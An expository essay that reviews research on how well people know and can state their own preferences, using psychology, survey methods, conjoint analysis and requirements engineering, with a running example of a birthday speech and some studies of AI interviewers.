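Researchers showed 43 female students five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh, and three humorous ones with cartoon animals or captioned cats. About half of the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. Every student then rated the posters and privately chose one to take home. Of the 21 students who gave no reasons, 20 took the Monet or the Van Gogh, compared with 14 of the 22 who gave reasons. Those who gave reasons had written many good things about the humorous posters, and what they wrote strongly predicted their ratings,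 with an average correlation of 0.93.

An average of 25 days later, a researcher telephoned and reached 40 of the students. She asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and how much money they would want for it. On a satisfaction scale combining their answers, with an average of zero, students who had given reasons scored −0.26 and the others 0.26. Wilson and colleagues think the effect of giving reasons wore off. Once at home, the students went back to their usual way of looking at pictures, and a poster of a cat appealed to them less.

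Changed choices may not fully explain the result, because students who gave reasons and still chose an art poster were also less satisfied than those who chose one without giving reasons (−0.10 against 0.23). These subgroups are small, and the students' own choices determined who was in them, so the difference may mean little. But listing reasons could make people less satisfied with a choice even when it doesn't change what they choose.

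Giving reasons mostly harmed students who had taken few art courses. Their satisfaction fell from 0.21 to −0.54 when they gave reasons, compared with 0.14 to −0.02 among those with more training. People who know a subject may have the words for what they respond to, or more consistent opinions about it. Wilson and colleagues also expect little trouble with something like a can opener, because the reasons people can give for liking one are probably the real ones. It is therefore safer to ask most people for a checklist for a spreadsheet formula than for a speech.

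Wilson and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who focused on their feelings without trying to explain them did not change their attitudes in this way. If so, asking Ines which draft she prefers is less risky than asking her why. This doesn't mean she would choose better without thinking. In an early study of "unconscious thought", 60% of people picked the best of four fictional cars after a distraction, compared with 25% after deliberating. Many researchers then failed to reproduce the result, and The MIT Press Reader describes a later experiment with almost 400 people that found no advantage for distraction in any condition.

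### Recovering the weights from judgements

Each of the experiments above tests a few influences at a time. Psychologists use a method called policy capturing to estimate how much weight one person gives to each of several features. It could work as follows with Ines.

1. A researcher chooses features, or cues, that might matter to her: a specific story, a closing toast, a length of under two minutes, and thanks to the guests.
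2. The researcher writes 16 speeches, one for every combination of the four features. Each feature then appears equally often with and without every other.
3. Ines reads the speeches and gives each one an overall rating. These are holistic judgements.
4. A regression finds the weights that best reproduce her ratings.
5. Ines divides 100 points among the features to show how much she thinks each one counted, and the researcher compares her points with the fitted weights.

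The regression in the fourth step has the same form as a checklist:

$$y = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + b_3x_3 + b_4x_4 + e$$

Here $y$ is Ines's rating of a speech, $x_i$ is 1 if the speech has feature $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $b_i$ is the fitted weight. The last term, $e$, is the part of her rating that the weighted sum misses. Self-insight is the degree to which the reported and fitted weights agree. Suppose that the results, with the fitted weights rescaled to add up to 100, are these:

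| Feature | Points Ines reports | Points fitted to her ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Specific story | 35 | 70 |
| Closing toast | 25 | 20 |
| Under two minutes | 20 | 5 |
| Thanks the guests | 20 | 5 |

The two columns have a correlation of 0.99, so by the usual measure Ines knows herself almost perfectly. But a checklist built from her report would give 65 points to a speech with everything except the story and 35 to a speech with only the story, while her actual ratings favour the story by 70 to 30. A high correlation shows that she has the features in roughly the right order, but a rubric also needs to reflect how much more one feature matters to her than another.

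Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found errors like this when they reviewed the early research in 1971. Judges generally overestimated how much they relied on minor cues and underestimated how much they relied on a few major ones. People who think they balance many considerations often use only two or three. If Ines is like them, she may have listed the right features but spread the points too evenly.

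Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that such comparisons try to recover a person's policy twice, once from statistics and once from the person's own description, and a mismatch could come from either attempt. The regression can mislead if Ines uses a rule that no weighted sum can express, like the rule about jokes in formal speeches. It can also mislead if the examples vary too little. If every speech in the set lasts between 110 and 130 seconds, length will get almost no fitted weight, even though she would hate a twenty-minute speech and is right to say that length matters to her.

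*Introspective access to value based multi attribute choice processes* addresses part of this problem. Its participants chose between options that varied on several attributes, then reported how much weight they gave each attribute and whether they had used any of three common shortcuts. The researchers fitted models of both the weights and the choice method to each person's choices, so a person who used a shortcut would not necessarily appear to have poor self-knowledge.

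### What people can recognise

People rarely have to express their priorities in points, so they might know them better than their numbers suggest. *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (Reilly and Doherty, 1992) therefore tested recognition instead. Students saw sets of weights fitted to different people's judgements and were asked to find their own. Many of them could, which is hard to explain if people have no access to what drives their judgements.

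This is some of the best laboratory evidence in favour of personal checklists. It also suggests that a system could fit several candidate rubrics to Ines's past choices and ask her which one describes her, instead of having her write one from scratch. But a person can recognise her weights by one unusual entry. If Ines is the only person in the group who cares mainly about the story, she can pick out her own weights without knowing how much the toast or the length affects her.

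*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* reports an experiment in which 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policies from sets that also described their colleagues' policies. The doctors were no better at identifying the policies they had stated themselves than those the researchers had derived statistically. Some of the gap between stated and fitted weights may therefore come from statements that people make up for the occasion and would not repeat.

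Stated weights can still predict choices quite well. In some of the follow-up studies on choosing a car, researchers asked people how important each attribute was to them. According to The MIT Press Reader, most people chose the car that scored highest when the researchers added up those ratings, whether they had deliberated, been distracted or answered at once. This comes close to a direct success for a checklist written by its user. However, the cars were fictional and described only by written attributes such as mileage and boot space. The experimenters supplied the list, so people didn't have to discover attributes such as "sounds like me" for themselves.

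### When a simple sum beats the expert

Checklists have a stronger record in predicting facts. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinical psychologists who had judged from personality-test results whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a weighted sum of the test results to each clinician's judgements, without using the correct diagnoses. The clinicians' judgements had an average correlation of 0.28 with the correct diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the weighted sums.

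Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that a formula could predict better than people even with crude weights. In Goldberg's data, giving every cue the same weight produced a correlation of 0.34, higher than either the clinicians or the models of them achieved. When Dawes compared predictions of how well graduate students would do, the correlations were 0.19 for the admissions committee, 0.25 for a model of the committee and 0.48 for equal weights. People still had to choose the cues and know whether a high value on each was good or bad, but adding the cues with equal weights then gave better predictions than people's own judgment.

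The lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik devised, helps to explain why. It treats a judge as looking at some hidden fact through a set of visible cues. Researchers fit one weighted sum that predicts the fact from the cues and another that predicts the judge's ratings. The judge's accuracy $r_a$, the correlation between ratings and facts, is then

$$r_a = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

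$R_e$ measures how well a weighted sum predicts the fact, and $R_s$ measures how well a weighted sum predicts the judge's judgment. $G$ is the correlation between the two sums' predictions. $C$ is the correlation between what the two sums miss, so it is positive if the judge picks up something real that no weighted sum contains.

The sum fitted to a judge's own ratings has an accuracy of $GR_e$. With $G = 0.8$, $R_e = 0.7$ and $R_s = 0.8$, that is 0.56. If $C$ is zero, the judge's own accuracy is only 0.45, because her departures from the sum are all noise, such as the effects of tiredness or a change of mood between cases. If $C$ is 0.3, her accuracy is 0.58, slightly higher than the sum's. In Goldberg's study, the clinicians' departures from their fitted sums evidently added more noise than insight.

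*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled studies that used this equation and found fairly high accuracy on average, with little overall difference between laboratory and field. The published version (2008) covers 249 task environments and about five decades of research. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* objects that earlier reviews did not properly correct for measurement error, which can bias estimates of how much studies differ. These reviews concern how well people judge the world. The equation has no term for what judges say about their own weights, so high accuracy is not evidence of self-insight.

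### Predicting an outcome and matching a taste

A model can diagnose patients more accurately than a clinician because the correct diagnosis doesn't depend on what the clinician thinks. Ines's reaction to a speech has no such independent answer. If the aim is to match her ratings, they are the standard, and a weighted sum can at best equal them. What the sum leaves out may be noise, but it may also be the interaction between the joke and the story, or the quality that she can only call "more me". Goldberg and Dawes could discard what their models left out because the diagnoses and the students' later results showed that it was mostly useless, but there is no outside result against which to check a taste.

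Researchers can estimate how much of the variation in Ines's ratings is noise by asking her to rate the same speeches twice. Suppose her two sets of ratings have a correlation of 0.81. Then about 81% of the variation is stable, and even a perfect model would have a correlation of only about 0.9 with either set. If the best weighted sum has a correlation of 0.7 with her ratings, it accounts for 49% of the variation. It misses another 32% that is consistent enough to be part of her taste. Both the 81% and the 32% would be too high if she remembered her first ratings and repeated them.

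Dawes's argument still has some force here, because Ines may come to regret the draft she picks tonight. Suppose her choice is judged by how she feels about the speech after the dinner, just as the students' choices were judged by how they felt about their posters after 25 days. She may predict that feeling badly, and a model might predict it better. A weighted sum fitted to many of her past choices could then pick a draft she would be happier with than the one she picks tonight. Taking the weights from her explanations instead would be risky. The reasons that Wilson and colleagues' students gave predicted their ratings on the day very well, but giving reasons left them less happy with the posters they took home.

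## What survey and market research learned about asking people directly

Pollsters and market researchers have to ask people what matters to them, even if psychologists doubt the answers. For decades they have tested their own questions by randomly splitting a sample in half and giving each half a different version. One of the largest differences they have found comes from whether people see a list of possible answers.

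### Open and closed questions

A closed question offers a list of answers to choose from, and an open one lets people answer in their own words. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser used both to ask Americans what is most important for children to learn to prepare them for life. When given a list, 61.5% chose "to think for themselves", but only 4.6% gave an answer in that category when there was no list.

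Neither figure is obviously right. Some people may agree that children should think for themselves but not have it in mind when an interviewer calls. Others may find it too obvious to mention. Martin (2006), in *Survey Questionnaire Construction*, notes that people follow the ordinary rules of conversation in interviews and leave out what they believe the interviewer already knows. The list may also have attracted people who just liked the sound of the phrase.

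A list of options hides the wants it leaves out. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) describes an experiment in which Schuman and Presser asked people what they most wanted in a job. When offered five options, 59.1% chose important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment, and only 1% gave an answer that was not on the list. When asked without a list, 21.3% said something similar to "accomplishment", and nearly 60% named things outside the five options, such as pleasant work or good conditions. Schuman and Presser then rebuilt the list from these open answers, but it still covered only 58% of what people volunteered.

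Adding an "other" box generally doesn't help, according to *Question and Questionnaire Design* (Krosnick and Presser, 2009), because people tend to keep to the choices in front of them. Martin describes a survey about the country's most important problem that began just as a cold spell raised fears of an energy shortage. One in five people mentioned food or energy shortages in answer to the open question. Only one person volunteered that answer to the closed question, which didn't list it.

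A missing item should therefore be interpreted differently in the two formats. If a chatbot shows Ines a list of criteria for her speech and asks whether it looks right, her approval is poor evidence that the list is complete. If she describes the speech in her own words, we can infer little from what she leaves out, since she never asked for her father's name to be right but would still want it to be.

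Asking openly first and then showing a list would catch some omissions of both kinds. *Using cognitive interviewing to bridge the intent‐interpretation gap* compared two ways of asking mothers in India what advice they had received about feeding a child. More mothers reported receiving advice when interviewers named eight pieces of it one by one than when they had to recall it unprompted, though some of the extra yeses may have been wrong. Follow-up questions can also bring out reasons that first answers could leave out. *Measuring What Is Top of Mind* (Haaland, Roth and colleagues, 2024) describes AI-assisted interviews about why people don't own shares, which uncovered reasons such as a belief that shareholders must trade constantly.

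Answers to open-ended questions are still useful. Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, tested them in an experiment and concluded that, on balance, they reflect people's important concerns. They are better evidence that a person cares about what she mentions than that she doesn't care about what she leaves out.

### What people ask of AI in their own words

The PRISM survey asked 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries to imagine giving an AI model principles to follow in every task, and to describe in two to five sentences how it should and shouldn't behave. The answers averaged 40 words, and the median participant spent 13 minutes on the whole survey of about 20 questions. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) sorted the answers by the values they expressed.

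Truthfulness came up in 49% of answers. Friendliness and support came next at 23%, followed by usefulness and politeness at 22% each. Only 2% asked for privacy, though the others may still care who reads their conversations. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale think people probably left out qualities they took for granted.

The question also influenced the answers. It gave professional help and storytelling as examples of situations where an AI might behave differently, and people who wanted the AI to adapt often mentioned those examples.

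Even truth, the most popular request, is hard to turn into a criterion. Some people who asked for it wanted the consensus of experts, some wanted every side of an argument, and some wanted facts that others find offensive. Many requests came with conditions that an unconditional criterion would misstate, such as no abusive language "unless expressly requested". Two people who independently coded a sample of the answers agreed only moderately on which values the answers contained (a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). An AI model that turns 40 words from one user into a rubric has much the same task.

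### Preferences that form during questioning

Ines had no view on whether her speech should end with a toast or a quiet line, but she would probably answer if a chatbot asked. Kalton and Schuman report that 30% of people gave opinions on proposed laws that hardly anyone could have heard of, but 10% or fewer did when the question included a "no opinion" option. Small changes in wording can also change answers. In a famous experiment described by Martin, support for free speech was over 20 percentage points higher when people were asked whether the government should "forbid" speeches against democracy than when they were asked whether it should "allow" them. Ines may likewise answer differently if a chatbot asks whether to rule out jokes than if it asks whether to allow them.

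People can also contradict themselves about options they understand perfectly well. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews experiments on this, including one in a Las Vegas casino with bets like these:

- The safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24.
- The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

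Gamblers chose between a safer bet and a long shot, each worth nine chips on average, and picked each about equally often. They then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot. Slovic's explanation is that people focus on the amounts of money when they name a price and on the chances of winning when they choose. In a later study, such reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes instead of money.

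A second kind of experiment is closer to setting the weights in a rubric. When people chose between two road-safety programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives but cost more per life saved. Other people saw the same problem with one number missing and filled it in to make the programmes equally good. Judging by their answers, only 4% would have picked that programme. In general, people give the most important feature more weight when they choose than when they work out an exact trade-off. Ines might therefore give the story more weight when choosing between drafts than when asked how many extra minutes it is worth, and it isn't clear which weight a checklist should use.

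The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the betting results, testing 13 possible objections, but the reversals persisted. Other researchers eventually eliminated them in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Practice can evidently make preferences more consistent, but Ines will give only one speech for her father's seventieth birthday, so she won't get that practice.

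Slovic and two colleagues concluded that people who design surveys about complex values should work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". An interview that helps Ines make up her mind could be useful to her, but would also give the interviewer some influence over what she ends up wanting.

### When everything is important

When people are asked to weight a checklist by rating how important each item is, their answers bunch near the top of the scale. Colorado College's *Question Format*, a teaching page, warns that if the items are things like the taste and nutritional value of food, most people will give all of them the highest rating. In a survey on the purposes of American public education, reported in Education Next's *The Year in Public Opinion on U.S. K–12 Education Policy*, 86% rated teaching subjects such as reading and maths "very important",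 70% said the same of free education for every child, and 66% of teaching civics. Many people must have given at least two of them the same rating. If Ines calls every item on her checklist essential, the weights are equal and the score is just the number of items ticked.

Ranking forces people to say which items matter more to them. When Americans were asked in 2018 which quality is most important for children to learn, the responses ranged from 41.6% for thinking for themselves to 0.2% for popularity, according to Demo Memo's *What's the Most Important Thing Children Should Learn?* (2021). But ranking a long list is tedious, and people find the middle items especially hard to order.

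Best-worst choice makes this easier because people see a few items at a time and pick only the most and least important. Suppose Ines sees the story, the toast, the length and the thanks, and picks the story as most important and the thanks as least. Those two answers settle five of the six comparisons, all but the toast against the length. With a longer list, she would see several overlapping sets, and an item's score could be the number of times she picked it as most important minus the number of times she picked it as least important.

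Both methods measure only relative importance, so someone who cares strongly about all four items can give the same answers as someone who barely cares about any of them.

### Conjoint analysis and stated weights

Market researchers often infer importance instead of asking about it. In conjoint analysis, people judge whole products, and the researcher works out the weight of each attribute from their judgements, much as in policy capturing. In a minimal example, Ines ranks four speeches that differ in two attributes, and the researcher scores them from four points for her favourite down to one for her least favourite.

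| Speech | Specific story | Length | Points from her ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | yes | 2 minutes | 4 |
| Q | yes | 4 minutes | 3 |
| R | no | 2 minutes | 2 |
| S | no | 4 minutes | 1 |

The weight of each attribute is the difference between two averages:

$$w_{\text{story}} = \frac{4+3}{2} - \frac{2+1}{2} = 2, \qquad w_{\text{short}} = \frac{4+2}{2} - \frac{3+1}{2} = 1$$

The story appears to matter twice as much as brevity only if her ranks are treated as evenly spaced. If she had instead rated the speeches 10, 9, 2 and 1, the order would be the same but the weights would be 8 and 1. Her ranking proves only that she would accept two extra minutes to get the story. To learn more, the researcher has to offer harder trades, such as a ten-minute speech with the story against a two-minute speech without it. If she picks the short one, saving eight minutes matters more to her than the story,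 so the importance of length depends on which lengths are possible.

The direct alternative is to ask Ines for self-explicated weights. She rates how desirable each version of an attribute is and divides 100 points among the attributes, in effect writing her own rubric. If she gives 60 points to the story and 40 to a two-minute length, the four speeches score 100, 60, 40 and 0, which matches the order of her ranking.

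In 1997 V. Srinivasan and Chan Su Park tested this approach against a more elaborate one that added conjoint questions. The simple stated weights predicted which jobs MBA students later accepted about as well as the elaborate method did. In 2011 Oded Netzer and Srinivasan reported better predictions from an adaptive version, in which people first rank the attributes and then divide points between two at a time. A computer chooses the pairs.

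These results are encouraging for personal checklists. They are also consistent with the evidence that people report their weights inaccurately, because quite different weights can put the same options in the same order, as the example shows. Stated weights also have a practical advantage when there are many attributes, because people who judge whole products with a dozen features may ignore most of them. However, the researchers supplied the attributes, as they did with the fictional cars, and a job-seeker has usually thought about attributes like salary and location for months.

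### When the choice is only imaginary

Most conjoint and self-explicated surveys share a weakness because respondents don't have to spend any money when they answer. People often say they would pay more for something than they pay when the money is real. Economists call this difference hypothetical bias, and it can affect imaginary choices between products as well as direct statements.

Slovic discusses a related difficulty with surveys that ask what people would pay for a better environment. In one experiment, participants chose between cleaner air and a better computer, and also put a price on each. 41% of them chose cleaner air but put a higher price on the computer. This suggests that people favour the nobler option when a question invites them to give reasons, though it doesn't measure hypothetical bias, because no money changed hands in either task. A checklist of wishes for an AI system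 may have the same effect, leading a user to ask for sources after every claim and then never open one.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also looked at 50 of the PRISM participants' conversations with AI models. In two, the user picked the answer with the most errors, although truthfulness was the most common request in the survey. Two cases are only anecdotal evidence, and these users may have wanted the truth but missed the errors. PRISM's importance ratings can be compared with its ratings of actual responses on a larger scale. The MBA students are evidence on the other side, because their stated weights were consistent with the real jobs they chose.

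### One respondent and the average

Survey methods work best for groups. With 1,500 answers, the margin of error on the 49% who asked for truthfulness is about 2.5 percentage points, if the participants are treated as a random sample. But using that percentage to guess whether any one participant asked for truthfulness is little more accurate than tossing a coin.

Kalton and Schuman explain that because no record can confirm an opinion, researchers compare the answers of groups given different forms of a question. The comparison shows how much the average answer changed, but not which people would have answered differently. Analysts often trust differences between groups, such as men and women, more than the percentages, hoping that the effect of the question cancels out. But it does not always cancel out, and in the experiment about jobs, men were more likely than women to value pay and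 advancement when they saw the list, but not when they answered in their own words.

Conjoint analysis can produce weights for one person, but she may have to judge dozens of products. To shorten the survey, researchers often combine her answers with everybody else's:

$$\hat{w} = k\,w_{\text{own}} + (1-k)\,\bar{w}$$

Here $w_{\text{own}}$ is the weight that her own answers suggest, $\bar{w}$ is the group's average, and $k$ is between 0 and 1 and grows as she gives more answers and more consistent ones. If Ines's answers give the story a weight of 8, the average is 2, and $k$ is 0.25, her estimated weight is 3.5. Moving weights toward the average usually reduces the error across a whole sample, but it gives the people with the most unusual tastes weights that suit someone with more ordinary tastes.

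Testing a checklist on one person's new choices gives only a rough estimate of its accuracy. If the checklist picks the draft that Ines prefers in 16 out of 20 new pairs, its true accuracy for her could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. Narrowing that range would require more pairs, and reading even 20 pairs of birthday speeches would take her longer than writing one herself.

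## Unstated requirements in software projects

Requirements engineering is the practice of finding out what a system's users need, before and while developers build it. A company that will spend a year building software can reasonably spend weeks questioning its customer. An analyst gathers requirements from the customer and usually writes them into a specification, which developers build from and testers later check the system against. A specification is a kind of rubric written before the work exists. Specifications often turn out to be incomplete, even when trained people write them and the customer badly wants the project to succeed.

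### Why customers leave things out

*Unknown knowns* (2011) gives several reasons why a customer might not tell an analyst something the analyst needs to know. She may see an advantage in keeping it to herself, or not realise that it matters. She may try to explain it and fail, or not know that she knows it. Customers also leave out features that seem too obvious to mention, and they don't ask for things they have never imagined. A salon owner who has always used a paper diary may not think to ask for automatic reminders.

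Requirements engineers call most of this "tacit knowledge". They use the term more broadly than Polanyi did, to include things the customer could easily say if asked. In their sense, Ines has tacit knowledge both of her parents' divorce and of whatever makes a draft "more me".

In 2013, Vincenzo Gervasi and colleagues sorted tacit knowledge into categories borrowed from a press briefing Donald Rumsfeld gave as US defence secretary. Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi applied these categories to practice interviews in *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (2016). The last three examples here come from those interviews.

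| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known known | The customer has told the analyst | Ship inspectors want new software to resemble the old |
| Known unknown | The customer hasn't said it, but the analyst knows or suspects there is something to ask about | How an office currently monitors its EU-funded projects |
| Unknown known | The customer knows it, and the analyst has no idea that it exists | An art historian's picture archives are on paper |
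| Unknown unknown | Neither of them knows it | A new type of lift may need safety certification |

An art historian wanted software to help attribute paintings to artists. An analyst assumed the archives were digital and asked which file format they used, and only then learned there were no files.

Gervasi's framework also has a formal definition of tacit knowledge. In the version that Ferrari and colleagues use, $k^*$ is the information the analyst needs, $k$ is what the customer actually says, and the subscripts stand for customer and analyst:

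$$\text{tacit}(k^*) = \text{relevant}(k^*) \wedge \text{accessible}_c(k^*) \wedge \neg\text{expressible}_c(k^*) \wedge \text{articulated}_c(k) \wedge \neg\text{accessible}_a(k^*)$$

The customer has relevant information in mind but can't express it fully, so she says something connected with it and the analyst misses the rest. For example, an art historian said he used "the connoisseurship method" but didn't describe the procedure. The analyst had never heard of the method and asked about it.

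Ferrari and colleagues argue that such moments of confusion are useful. In 34 interviews with 18 people, they collected 232 remarks that the analyst had found ambiguous. Clearing up the ambiguity revealed something new in 91% of cases with software engineers and 96% with experts from other fields. They classified the remarks themselves, and they warn that the interviews were not a rigorous study. Their count also can't include misunderstandings that nobody noticed. If an AI model writes a criterion from its own reading of Ines's word "warm" and detects no ambiguity, nothing prompts it to check what she meant.

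In one interview, the customer, a doctor, wanted software to reduce unnecessary referrals to skin specialists, but then complained about general practitioners who prescribed the wrong drugs. The analyst pointed out that this was a different problem. After hesitating for ten seconds, the doctor decided that the main aim was to help general practitioners recognise severe conditions. The transcript doesn't show whether he had this aim all along or formed it during those ten seconds.

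### Looking for unknown unknowns

Sutcliffe and Sawyer (2013), in *Requirements Elicitation*, reviewed which techniques might uncover each category. A well-planned interview can deal with known unknowns, because the analyst already knows what to ask. For unknown knowns, they recommend open-ended questions and think that watching people work can also reveal them, with some luck. They see only limited potential in workshops and prototypes for either kind of unexpected discovery. These ratings are their judgements from the literature, not measurements.

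They find no single solution for unknown unknowns, but interviewing more people helps, as does observing for longer and in more varied settings. For entirely new kinds of system, they suggest that users and developers invent the design together.

A larger sample is no use when the checklist is for Ines alone. Other people who have given birthday speeches could still suggest questions, such as whether the room will have a microphone or whether any guests speak another language, but Ines would have to decide which of these matter to her.

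### Features that people notice only when they are missing

The Japanese quality researcher Noriaki Kano and three colleagues published a model in 1984 that helps explain which wants people volunteer. They separated satisfaction with having a feature from dissatisfaction with lacking it. To classify a feature, a researcher asks a customer how she would feel if the product had it and how she would feel if it didn't. For each question, the customer can answer that she would like it, expect it, feel neutral about it, put up with it or dislike it.

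| Feature of a salon's booking system | If present | If absent | Kano's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't lose appointments | Expects it | Dislikes it | Must-be |
| Loads quickly | Likes it | Dislikes it | One-dimensional |
| Suggests a regular customer's usual appointment | Likes it | Neutral | Attractive |

If an interviewer asks the owner what she would like, she will probably mention speed. She takes it for granted that the system will keep her appointments, so she may not mention this until it loses one. She may not mention the suggestions either, because she doesn't know software can make them. Interviews therefore tend to favour one-dimensional features, such as speed. Features also change class over time, as customers come to expect what once delighted them.

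Points earned elsewhere shouldn't make up for failing on a must-be feature. In Ines's speech, her father's name is one of these features. A mistake in it would ruin the speech, though the correct name shouldn't earn much praise.

Kano's two questions can show which features on a list are must-be, which helps in weighting the list, and they work for one person as well as for a market. But somebody has to think of a feature before asking about it, so the questionnaire can't find must-be features that everyone forgot.

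### How often companies report the problem

The largest set of evidence on how common such omissions are comes from a survey series called *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (NaPiRE). In a 2016 paper of the same name, Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues analysed answers from 228 companies in ten countries. Respondents saw a list of 21 problems, chose the five most critical in their experience, and marked any that had been a major cause of project failure.

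| Problem | Companies listing it among their top five | Companies blaming it for project failure |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or hidden requirements | 109 (48%) | 43 |
| Poor communication with the customer | 93 (41%) | 45 |
| Changing goals or requirements | 76 (33%) | 39 |

Respondents complained most often about incomplete or hidden requirements, but 39% of the companies that chose this problem blamed it for a failed project, compared with 51% for changing goals. One possible reason is that teams can often fix an omission with extra work. The effects respondents mentioned most were delays, rework after the system was built, and poor quality.

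Agile companies, which build software in short cycles and show it to customers often, ranked incomplete or hidden requirements among their five worst problems almost as often as companies that planned everything first. Among small companies, 60% of agile ones and 64% of plan-first ones did so. Among large companies, the figures were 44% and 47%. Only 11 small plan-first companies were included, and agile teams may find omissions sooner even if they complain about them as much.

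The survey can't show how many requirements were missing or how much harm their absence did. One invited person answered from memory for each company, or for each business unit of a large one. The ready-made list may have prompted complaints that respondents wouldn't have volunteered, as Schuman and Presser's lists did. The item "Incomplete and/or hidden" also covers both analysts who forgot to ask and customers who couldn't say what they wanted. Respondents most often attributed this problem to weak qualifications and inexperience on the requirements team, which each made up about 9% of the reported causes.

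### Which ways of asking work best

*Effectiveness of Requirements Elicitation Techniques* (Davis, Dieste and colleagues, 2006) combined the results of earlier experiments and found that interviews, preferably structured ones, were among the most effective techniques. Card sorting, ranking and thinking aloud tended to do worse. Diagrams and other intermediate representations brought no clear benefit.

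Analysts' experience didn't appear to matter either, although the companies in NaPiRE blamed inexperience. The two findings may be compatible, since many experiments in this field use students and short, simple tasks, which give an experienced analyst little chance to use what she knows about an industry. Companies may also find it easy to blame junior staff.

The evidence is also limited. When Oscar Dieste and Natalia Juristo updated the review in 2011, they found 30 empirical studies, which had tested 43 techniques on 50 measures. Few comparisons can therefore rest on more than a couple of experiments. Even if an interview yields more requirements than card sorting, it may still miss what customers can't put into words.

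### One requirement from interview to correction

A prototype, or rough working version, lets customers react to something instead of describing it. Suppose a salon owner wants online booking.

1. In an interview, she says that customers should be able to book any stylist who is free. The analyst writes: "The system offers only times when the stylist has no other appointment."
2. A developer builds a simple calendar, and the owner tries it with last Saturday's bookings. It refuses a haircut at 10:30 because the stylist is colouring someone's hair from 10:00 to 11:30. The owner objects that the dye takes 40 minutes to develop, and the stylist always cuts somebody else's hair while it does.
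3. The analyst corrects the requirement: "An appointment can include periods when the stylist is free, and the system offers those periods to other customers." A tester can now check that a colouring with a gap from 10:30 to 11:10 leaves room for a 30-minute haircut but not for an hour-long one.

The prototype met the original requirement, so a grader with the first list would have given it full marks. The owner had arranged overlapping appointments for years and didn't think of this as a rule. She noticed the mistake only because she tested the prototype with a real Saturday's appointments. Three invented appointments that didn't overlap would have gone into the calendar without trouble, which is one reason prototypes can miss as much as Sutcliffe and Sawyer suggest.

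*Knowns and Unknowns*, by Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues, describes a project where testing at a desk was not enough. DNV, which inspects and certifies ships, was replacing the software that its roughly 1,000 surveyors used. Its developers held a three-day workshop with 50 surveyors, then ran tests every two or three months in which surveyors shared their screens. The researchers interviewed developers and surveyors and spent more than 80 hours following seven surveyors at work, sometimes through narrow storage tanks.

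In interviews, the surveyors had simplified their work and left out awkward details. On board, they had short, unpredictable breaks, for instance while the crew tested a tank for gas. DNV expected them to record faults in an app, but this required so many taps that they took photographs or wrote notes by hand instead. One surveyor decided within minutes of boarding to check all the explosion-proof lights, and found many faults. He called this a "gut feeling" and said that only years of experience could teach it.

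DNV also lost a useful feature when it replaced its paper checklists with digital ones. The paper lists marked new items in red, but surveyors had to search through menus to find them in the digital version. In Kano's terms, the red marking looks like a must-be feature, which surveyors might never have requested because they had always had it.

Sporsem and colleagues conclude that a few days of observation would have been worthwhile. Their evidence comes from one company, with no comparison group, and they don't report whether the software improved as a result. Observation would also be a poor way for the chatbot to find out what Ines wants, unless it could watch her rehearse.

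### Specifications against prototypes

*Prototyping Versus Specifying* (Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt, 1984) compared the two approaches using seven student teams at the University of California, Los Angeles. Each team developed the same small application, of 2,000 to 4,000 instructions. Four teams wrote specifications first and three built prototypes.

The prototyping teams produced software that performed about as well as the specifying teams' software, with roughly 40% less code and 45% less effort. It was easier to use and learn but scored somewhat lower on functionality and robustness. The specifying teams produced more coherent designs and software that was easier to integrate.

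This fits the idea that a list is good for qualities people can name in advance, while a prototype is better for qualities they have to experience. But seven teams is a very small sample. There are 35 ways to choose three teams out of seven, so even a result in which all three prototyping teams beat all four others on some measure would happen by luck one time in 35. With several measures, at least one such result would not be very surprising. The students were also building a small program for a course, so the experiment is weak evidence about large systems with many kinds of users. Part of the saving in effort may be due to the weaker functionality.

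Most later writers recommended using both approaches, according to Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage (1995), although few explained how to combine them. Breaux and Singhal (2026), in *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering*, expect developers to return to detailed written plans, because AI agents make code easy to produce and developers see less of it. But AI also makes prototypes easy to produce. A chatbot can write Ines ten drafts in less time than it would take to interview her, and people often revise their criteria once they see AI outputs.

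### AI interviewers

AI models can also conduct the interview. In *LLMREI* (Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang, 2025), GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, interviewed people, mostly computer science students, who played the owner of a hair salon or a ski resort. The researchers had listed 8 requirements for the salon and 12 for the resort. Across 33 interviews, the better of two prompts brought out 60.9% of the requirements fully and another 12.8% partly. Reviewers found about as many common interviewing mistakes in GPT-4o's interviews as an earlier study had found in interviews by trained students.

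These results are better evidence about the interviewer's thoroughness than about tacit knowledge. The participants had just read a description of what they were supposed to want, so their requirements did not depend on years of habit, and none of them would have to use the software. The prompt that elicited more requirements also led the model to suggest more ideas of its own, such as loyalty programmes, which sometimes steered the conversation. When a participant accepts such an idea, it is hard to tell whether they already wanted it or came to want it because the model suggested it.

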